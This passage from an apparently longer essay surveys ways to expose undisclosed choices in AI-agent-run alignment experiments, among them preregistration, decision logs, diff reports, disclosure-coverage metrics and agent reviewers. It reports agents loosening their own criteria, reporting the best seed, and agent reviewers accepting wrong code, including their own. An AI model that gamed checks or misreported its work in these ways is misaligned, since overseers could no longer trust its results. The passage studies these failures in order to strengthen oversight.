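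Bowkis and colleagues suggest that it could help to map dependencies between pieces of evidence in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which probabilities affect which others, as safety engineers sometimes do. This would work for a method that two papers both report using, but nobody can draw a link for a shared default that neither paper mentions.

Reducing the amount of evidence would simplify the dependencies. An agent could pick out the most important papers, but people would then have to trust its selection. Bowkis and colleagues also propose having an agent produce a few new studies that capture what the whole collection found. These studies would be scored by how well a second agent could predict the collection's conclusions from them. A shared mistake could easily survive this process, because studies that reproduce the collection's conclusions would score well even if those conclusions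 were wrong.

The proposal to test the research process itself looks more promising. One team would have agents hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team would try to find the errors with AI help. This would measure how many errors reviewers miss, although errors planted on purpose may differ from the ones that agents make by accident.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) recommends favouring safety techniques that fail for different reasons, even if they fail more often. In the worked example, adding a hundred evaluations with the same default would leave the chance of a joint failure at 5%. Adding just an eleventh evaluation that doesn't share the default would cut it to 2.5%, even if that evaluation is wrong half the time.

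## Documentation, checks and diff reports

If two studies share a default and neither mentions it, nobody can account for it, so remedies have to start inside each experiment. A researcher can settle choices before the run, have the agent record them as it works, or look for them afterwards. Clarifying questions can settle some choices early, but agents seldom ask about metrics or rules.

### Before the run: preregistration

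Researchers who preregister a study publish their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before they collect data. Psychologists adopted preregistration after many of their published findings failed to replicate. Vaccaro has adapted it to behavioural experiments in which AI agents are the subjects, and lists 31 choices that a researcher could otherwise adjust until the preferred result appears. Most of these choices also arise in experiments that an agent runs. The table applies the list to the comparison of a linear probe with asking the model directly.

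| Group | Choices on the list | What a plan for the probe would fix |
|---|---|---|
| Agent selection | model version, temperature, seeds, token and time limits | the exact version of the model whose activations the probe reads |
| Scaffolding | memory, tools, system message, number of agents | whether parallel agents see one another's scores |
| Prompts | exact wording, examples, order of instructions | "Did you lie?", word for word |
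| Experimental design | tasks, test items, number of samples | the kinds of lie for training and for testing |
| Response processing | parsing, refusals, retries | how to score a reply that is neither yes nor no |
| Analysis | outcome measure, averaging, statistical test, exclusions | AUROC, averaged over ten seeds, with fiction kept in |

If researchers specify a choice in advance, the agent has an instruction to follow, and a reviewer can check whether it did by comparing the plan with the code. For example, if the plan requires the mean result over ten seeds and the agent reports the best one, the reviewer can see that it departed from the plan. The agent still has to decide anything that nobody thought to include in the plan.

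A researcher could get around preregistration by trying many versions and then registering the one that worked. Vaccaro's template therefore includes a question about how many prompts and models the researcher tried beforehand. An accurate answer depends on the researcher's honesty, unless an agent ran the trials, in which case its log contains the history.

The template also allows plans that depend on early results, as long as the researcher sets the rule before seeing them. In one of Vaccaro's examples, the researcher plans to lengthen the context by 500 tokens if accuracy in a pilot is below 20%. The agent could likewise plan to report results both with and without fiction if the probe flags fiction as deceptive.

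Preregistration takes time, and a researcher may have to report a planned analysis that later looks like a poor choice. Vaccaro accepts departures from the plan if the researcher discloses and justifies them. Some economists doubt that preregistration is worth the trouble when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, but Vaccaro sees the low cost as a reason to commit to a plan in advance.

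Preregistration is better suited to testing a fixed hypothesis than to an open-ended search. Nobody could have preregistered the methods that Anthropic's weak-to-strong agents would invent, but the team could have preregistered a final test of the winning method on fresh seeds. In the August study, the agents did something similar for every method by writing a short paper before training.

In psychology, preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. This suggests less selective reporting, although researchers who preregister may also differ in other ways. There is no comparable evidence for research agents, and Alizadeh and colleagues saw Claude Code loosen criteria it had written itself. A plan therefore needs enforcement that doesn't depend on the agent.

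*SlowLab* (2026), a benchmark in which agents run a year of experiments they cannot undo, has such enforcement for its own protocol. The researchers computed a hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever a file changes, for each of 167 files. The software would not start the formal run unless every hash matched. The lock did not cover the preregistration documents, whose hashes the researchers recorded afterwards. This kind of lock catches later changes to a file, but not a default that was already there and that nobody noticed.

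### During the run: a decision log

In a decision log, the agent records each choice, the alternatives and its reason as it works. The instruction to keep one can be short. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) tells the agent to record the tasks completed, "technical choices including rationale" and the names of changed files, and not to delete or summarise earlier entries. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) uses a form with seven fields for each hypothesis, including the exact change to the code, the expected cost, the result and whether the agent kept the change. Discarded hypotheses stay in the log, so a reader can count the attempts behind a result.

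Neither format includes the alternatives considered, which a reader needs to judge whether a choice mattered. *Beyond FAIR Data* (2026), which deals with automated laboratory instruments, includes them, along with the goal, the evidence, the action taken and any human override. For the probe, an entry might read: "Layer 20, which scored best on validation data. Also considered: 16 and 24. Test scores seen so far: none." The last item is included because a choice made after seeing test scores may depend on them.

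An agent can write such entries with very little effort, but reading them takes time. *Beyond FAIR Data* argues that people should not have to explain every small adjustment, only consequential choices such as why they stopped an experiment. *Atlas* (2026), a paper on making sense of long agent runs, points out that an ordinary log lists choices in sequence, so the reader has to work out how they relate. It recommends a branching display of the directions an agent pursued, rejected or postponed, with links from each choice to the files it affected.

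A log is also of little use if the agent can edit it later. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), the agent may only add to its version-controlled records. It commits each plan before the experiments that use it, marks whether each claim is exploratory, and supplies a program that regenerates every reported number without calling a language model.

Decision logs mainly catch choices the agent made where the instructions left something open. They catch departures from the instructions only if the agent reports them honestly. No study appears to have compared research agents with and without a log, but the indirect evidence is encouraging. In a study by Xu and colleagues, an outside model answered far more questions from the full record of a coding task than from the agent's reports, so the information exists and a log only has to include it.

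### After the run: a diff report

Suppose an agent has carried out the one-sentence request to train a linear probe to detect deceptive answers and show that it beats asking the model directly. It reports an AUROC of 86% for the probe and 82% for asking directly. The figures in this example are invented. Someone then writes a diff report and reruns the experiment, changing one choice at a time.

| Specification text | What the agent did | Kind | Alternatives | Probe's lead in points | Does the result change? |
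|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a linear probe" | used layer 20 | gap | layer 16; layer 24 | +3; +4 | no |
| "a model's activations" | read the last token of the answer | gap | mean over the answer | +2 | no |
| "deceptive answers" | trained on facts stated under honest and deceptive instructions | gap | lies told under pressure | −3 | yes |
| "deceptive answers" | removed fiction from the test set | gap | keep fiction | +1 | no |
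| "beats" | compared AUROC | gap | balanced accuracy | −6 | yes |
| "asking the model directly" | gave the transcript to a different model | departure | ask the model itself, "Did you lie?" | −1 | yes |
| none | reported the best of ten seeds | gap | mean of ten seeds | +2 | no |

Three rows change the result, and two of them are gaps that a line-by-line check against the specification would miss. The −1 in the baseline row is small enough to be due to chance, so that comparison needs more data to support a conclusion.

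The changes in the rows marked "no" may not be harmless when combined. Averaging over the answer reduces the probe's lead by two points, keeping fiction reduces it by three, and averaging over the seeds reduces it by two. If these effects add up, the three changes together turn a lead of four points into a deficit of three. Checking this requires testing combinations of choices, and the table's eight alternatives produce 3 × 2⁶ = 192 of them. Testing them all still takes little compute for a probe, because only changes to the layer, the token position and the training examples require new training. Twelve sets of ten probes would cover all 192 combinations. The results would also show how typical the reported lead is, which is what the m-value measures.

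An agent that writes its own diff report may leave out the choices it didn't notice, so a different model should compare the text with the code. In *SciCoQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) measured how well 22 models do this. They collected 92 real discrepancies between published papers and their code, from bug reports and replication studies, and used GPT-5 to plant another 543. The best models found only 46.7% of the real ones.

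The hardest discrepancies to find were important steps in the code that the paper left out. A gap that an AI assistant filled silently would look the same to someone comparing the paper with the code. Baumgärtner and Gurevych suggest that these omissions are hard to find because a paper can serve as a checklist of things to look for in the code, but code contains many details that no paper needs to mention.

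Most of the discrepancies the models did report were real. For 20 papers, Baumgärtner and Gurevych manually checked the findings that were not already in their dataset, and confirmed 94% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 86% of GPT-5's. Including the known cases, the 20 papers had 129 discrepancies, more than six per paper. These papers are not typical, because each entered the dataset only after someone had found or planted a discrepancy in it.

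Checking a paper against its code works better when the search runs in both directions. *Dude* (Liu, Zhao et al., 2026) describes a system in which some agents take each statement in the paper and look for it in the code, while others take each notable step in the code and look for it in the paper. With GPT-5.4, the system found 80.4% of the SciCoQA discrepancies, compared with 58.7% for a single agent, while using only 7% more tokens. Averaged over four models, the gain was largest for steps missing from the paper.

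The search from code to paper needs a filter, because most lines of code don't affect the paper's conclusion. Without the filter, the share of correct reports fell from 93.7% to 74.3%, while the share of known discrepancies found rose by only about one percentage point. Which details are trivial also depends on the paper. For example, Liu and colleagues say that storing numbers in eight bits is essential to report in a paper on compressing models but peripheral in one on a new attention mechanism.

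### Disclosure coverage

To compare agents, or to test an instruction, researchers need a measure of how much an agent discloses. Lulla and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions*, define one for software libraries. Their paper is a plan for a study and has no results yet. They will count the libraries that an agent both used and named in its reply, and divide by the number it used. For research choices the equivalent is

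disclosure coverage = choices disclosed / choices made.

Lulla and Zhang predict that coverage will stay below 1 even when agents are explicitly told to list every new library. They will also check that each library an agent names exists and appears in the code. The equivalent check for an experiment is whether a reported "mean of ten seeds" was actually computed from ten seeds.

A program can list the libraries an experiment uses by reading the import statements, but there is no equivalent list for research choices. The total used to calculate coverage has to come from a checklist or a diff report, and if that misses undisclosed choices, coverage will look too high. Suppose an agent makes ten choices and discloses four. If the diff report finds those four and only two of the other six, measured coverage is 4/6, or 67%, when the true figure is 40%.

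A plain count also treats all choices alike. In the worked example, an agent that disclosed the layer, the token position, the removal of fiction and the choice of seed would have a coverage of 4/7, or 57%, although it had left out everything that changes the result by itself. Weighting each choice by its importance wᵢ fixes this:

weighted coverage = (sum of wᵢ over disclosed choices) / (sum of wᵢ over all choices).

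Natarajan and colleagues' shares of variance provide empirical weights for the choices made in training a probe. The wording of the instructions has a weight of 70.6, while the layer, the set of facts and the choice of tokens have a combined weight of 5.8. An agent that discloses every choice except the wording therefore has a plain coverage of 75% but a weighted coverage of only 8%. If it discloses only the wording, its plain coverage falls to 25% and its weighted coverage rises to 92%.

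Someone has to run the alternatives before assigning these weights, and the weights depend on which alternatives they ran. For example, the low weight for the choice of layer would not hold for an agent that might pick an early layer.

### Rebuilding the experiment from the written account

A second agent can also try to rebuild the experiment from the written account alone, as Kohler and colleagues' agents did with social-science papers. If the second agent gets a different result, the account may be incomplete.

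*Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) describes a "PROOF Ladder", a scale for checking work done with agents. At the fifth level, rebuilding, the researcher must reproduce the results with at least one different agent, using the publication as the plan. The publication must also state the range of values that would count as agreement for each output. For the probe, that might be a lead of two to six points. Choosing the range requires judgement, but reviewers can object to the choice if the range is published.

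On this ladder, the original researcher takes part in the rebuilding because they may have edited files by hand the first time. This makes it a weaker test of the written account. A researcher who remembers using layer 20 can tell the second agent, and then no one notices that the account left it out. In Kohler and colleagues' study, the original authors took no part, so the rebuilding relied on the written account alone.

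Having a second agent rebuild an experiment from its written account won't reveal gaps that both agents fill in the same way, and matching results don't show that either program follows the account. *Beyond the Text* (2026), which audits agents' papers against their files, makes this point and adds that inspecting code cannot confirm empirical results. A diff report and a rebuild therefore catch different failures.

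Rebuilding an experiment takes about as much work as running a second one, and the records needed to explain a difference in results are often missing. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientist systems, 83% of systems release their code but only 38% release seeds and records of their runs. Without the seeds, it is hard to tell whether a different result comes from a hidden choice or from chance.

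### Tying each claim to recorded evidence

*Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, by Hans and Bilionis, describes a workflow called Paper-replication that combines several of these records. The agent divides a paper into results to reproduce, called targets. It can mark a target as matched only when its files contain the output, a record of the run, a link to the code, settings and seed, a comparison with the paper, and the place where the result appears in the final report. A program checks the files, and the work isn't complete while any target lacks this evidence, even if the agent reports that it is.

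When the paper omits a detail, the agent must record the question, the assumption it made, a test of that assumption and the evidence for its final choice. This is more thorough than an ordinary log, which would record the guess without requiring a test.

The agents matched all 158 targets in Hans and Bilionis's twelve runs, three for each of four papers. Each run took between 1.2 and 13 hours. Because every run used the workflow, the study can't show how much the workflow improves on an ordinary prompt.

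The perfect score also leaves open how to divide a paper into targets, and repeated runs divided two of the papers differently. One run had 25 targets instead of 8 because it counted the panels of a composite figure separately, and a run on another paper had 15 instead of 9 because it included claims from the appendix. A higher count can therefore mean that a run covered more of the paper or only that it divided the paper more finely, and readers have to check the list of targets to tell which.

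The agents wrote their own rules for accepting a match, but had to do so before judging the output. All three runs chose the same kind of rule for 19 of 20 claims in one paper, but for only 5 of 11 in another. Some runs required a number to be close to the published one, while others required only the same pattern. When Hans and Bilionis applied fixed limits based on the papers, 37 of 39 numerical results passed. One of the two that failed had an error of 4.8%, above the 1% limit, but the agent's own rule had accepted it. Readers can see that rule in the records, but the workflow doesn't ensure that it is strict.

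### Unnoticed choices and unread logs

An agent cannot log a choice it didn't notice making. Most models in Ambig-DS never acknowledged the missing metric, so a log would have had no entry for it. A checklist is more useful here, because it includes the metric whether or not the agent has thought about it.

Some choices don't appear in the code. Common software for logistic regression penalises large weights unless the user turns the penalty off, so an agent can choose a probe's regularisation without ever specifying it. Saving every setting when the program runs, including defaults, would reveal such choices, which a comparison of the code with the text would probably miss.

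A log can also be too long to review in full. Anthropic's agents worked for 800 hours in the April experiment. If they had logged one decision every ten minutes, they would have produced 4,800 entries, and reading them at 30 seconds each would take 40 hours. An agent could mark the 5% it considers most important, which would cut the reading to two hours, but the reader would then depend on the agent's judgment of what matters, which was poor in the personas study.

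### Agents as reviewers

Delegating the review to another agent may be unreliable. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten coding agents as reviewers. It paired implementations that had failed hidden tests with correct ones that the same agent had written for the same request. Reviewers could write and run their own tests before accepting or rejecting each implementation. They were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

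Seven of the ten models accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong implementations. The other three, all GPT models, rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones. These three also accepted more of their own wrong implementations (68% to 82%) than of other agents' (37% to 52%).

The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, accepted 77% of the wrong implementations and rejected 8% of the correct ones. If 20% of all implementations are wrong, about 17% of the ones it accepts will be wrong.

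This looks much worse than the results for comparing papers with code, where most reported discrepancies were real. In that task the reviewer must name a specific mismatch, which people can check, whereas a verdict on a whole program gives them nothing specific to check. Both kinds of reviewer miss a lot, so a review that finds no problems is only weak evidence that there are none.

Outside information helped the agents much more than reviewing did. After a message that said only that verification had failed, they fixed between a third and a half of their mistakes in one round. With this message after each failure, the average share of 20-request projects they completed rose from 51% to 59%. For two models, naming the failing tests once helped as much as about three rounds of the basic failure message. New alignment experiments rarely have hidden tests, but a rerun that reverses the result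 could provide a similar signal and would also show which choice was responsible.

### Whether code can be checked against a specification

Bowkis and colleagues count writing experiment code among the crisp tasks, whose results experts can check. A post on an alignment research forum disputes this. Experiment code resembles code for a programming contest, but it doesn't come with the checker that makes contest code easy to check, and its specification never contains everything that matters. Whether the code is right may depend on problems that appear only during the work, such as unbalanced data or an unstable calculation. Anyone who checks the code against the specification has to judge what the researcher would have wanted, and reasonable experts may disagree about that.

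According to the post, mistakes are also unlikely to be discovered as the research goes on. Researchers look harder for bugs when a result disappoints them than when it is the one they hoped for. A scoring error that inflated PGR for certain methods could pass every automatic test and lead a team to abandon better methods. Documentation by the agent that wrote the code makes review easier, but it isn't independent evidence.

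The post concludes that people must understand the most important code themselves. That is a reasonable standard when a safety decision depends on the result, but it becomes harder to meet as agents write more of the code. People also don't always agree on what they find, as the manual checks in Kohler and colleagues' study showed. A diff report can direct experts' limited time to the choices that change the result, though it cannot settle such disagreements.

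### Remedies untested on alignment experiments

Two examples from alignment research come closest to these checks. In Anthropic's August study, each method was reviewed before training. Cooney and colleagues' work on the older deception probe was close to rebuilding it from the written account.

No published study appears to have tested preregistration, decision logs or full diff reports with research agents working on alignment, or to have measured their disclosure coverage. Apparently, no one has had a second agent systematically rebuild such experiments, rerun their outcome-critical choices, or applied the Paper-replication workflow to them.

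A first test would be inexpensive. Researchers could take a finished probe study with complete code, cut its specification down to one sentence, and give that sentence to agents with and without an instruction to keep a decision log. Disclosure coverage would be the share of the removed details for which an agent reports its choice. Detecting a rise in coverage from 50% to 70%, at a 5% significance level and 80% power, takes about 90 choices per group. At eight choices per run, that is about a dozen runs per group, or somewhat more because choices within a run are not independent. Rerunning the study with alternative choices would then show whether the logs included the choices that change the result.
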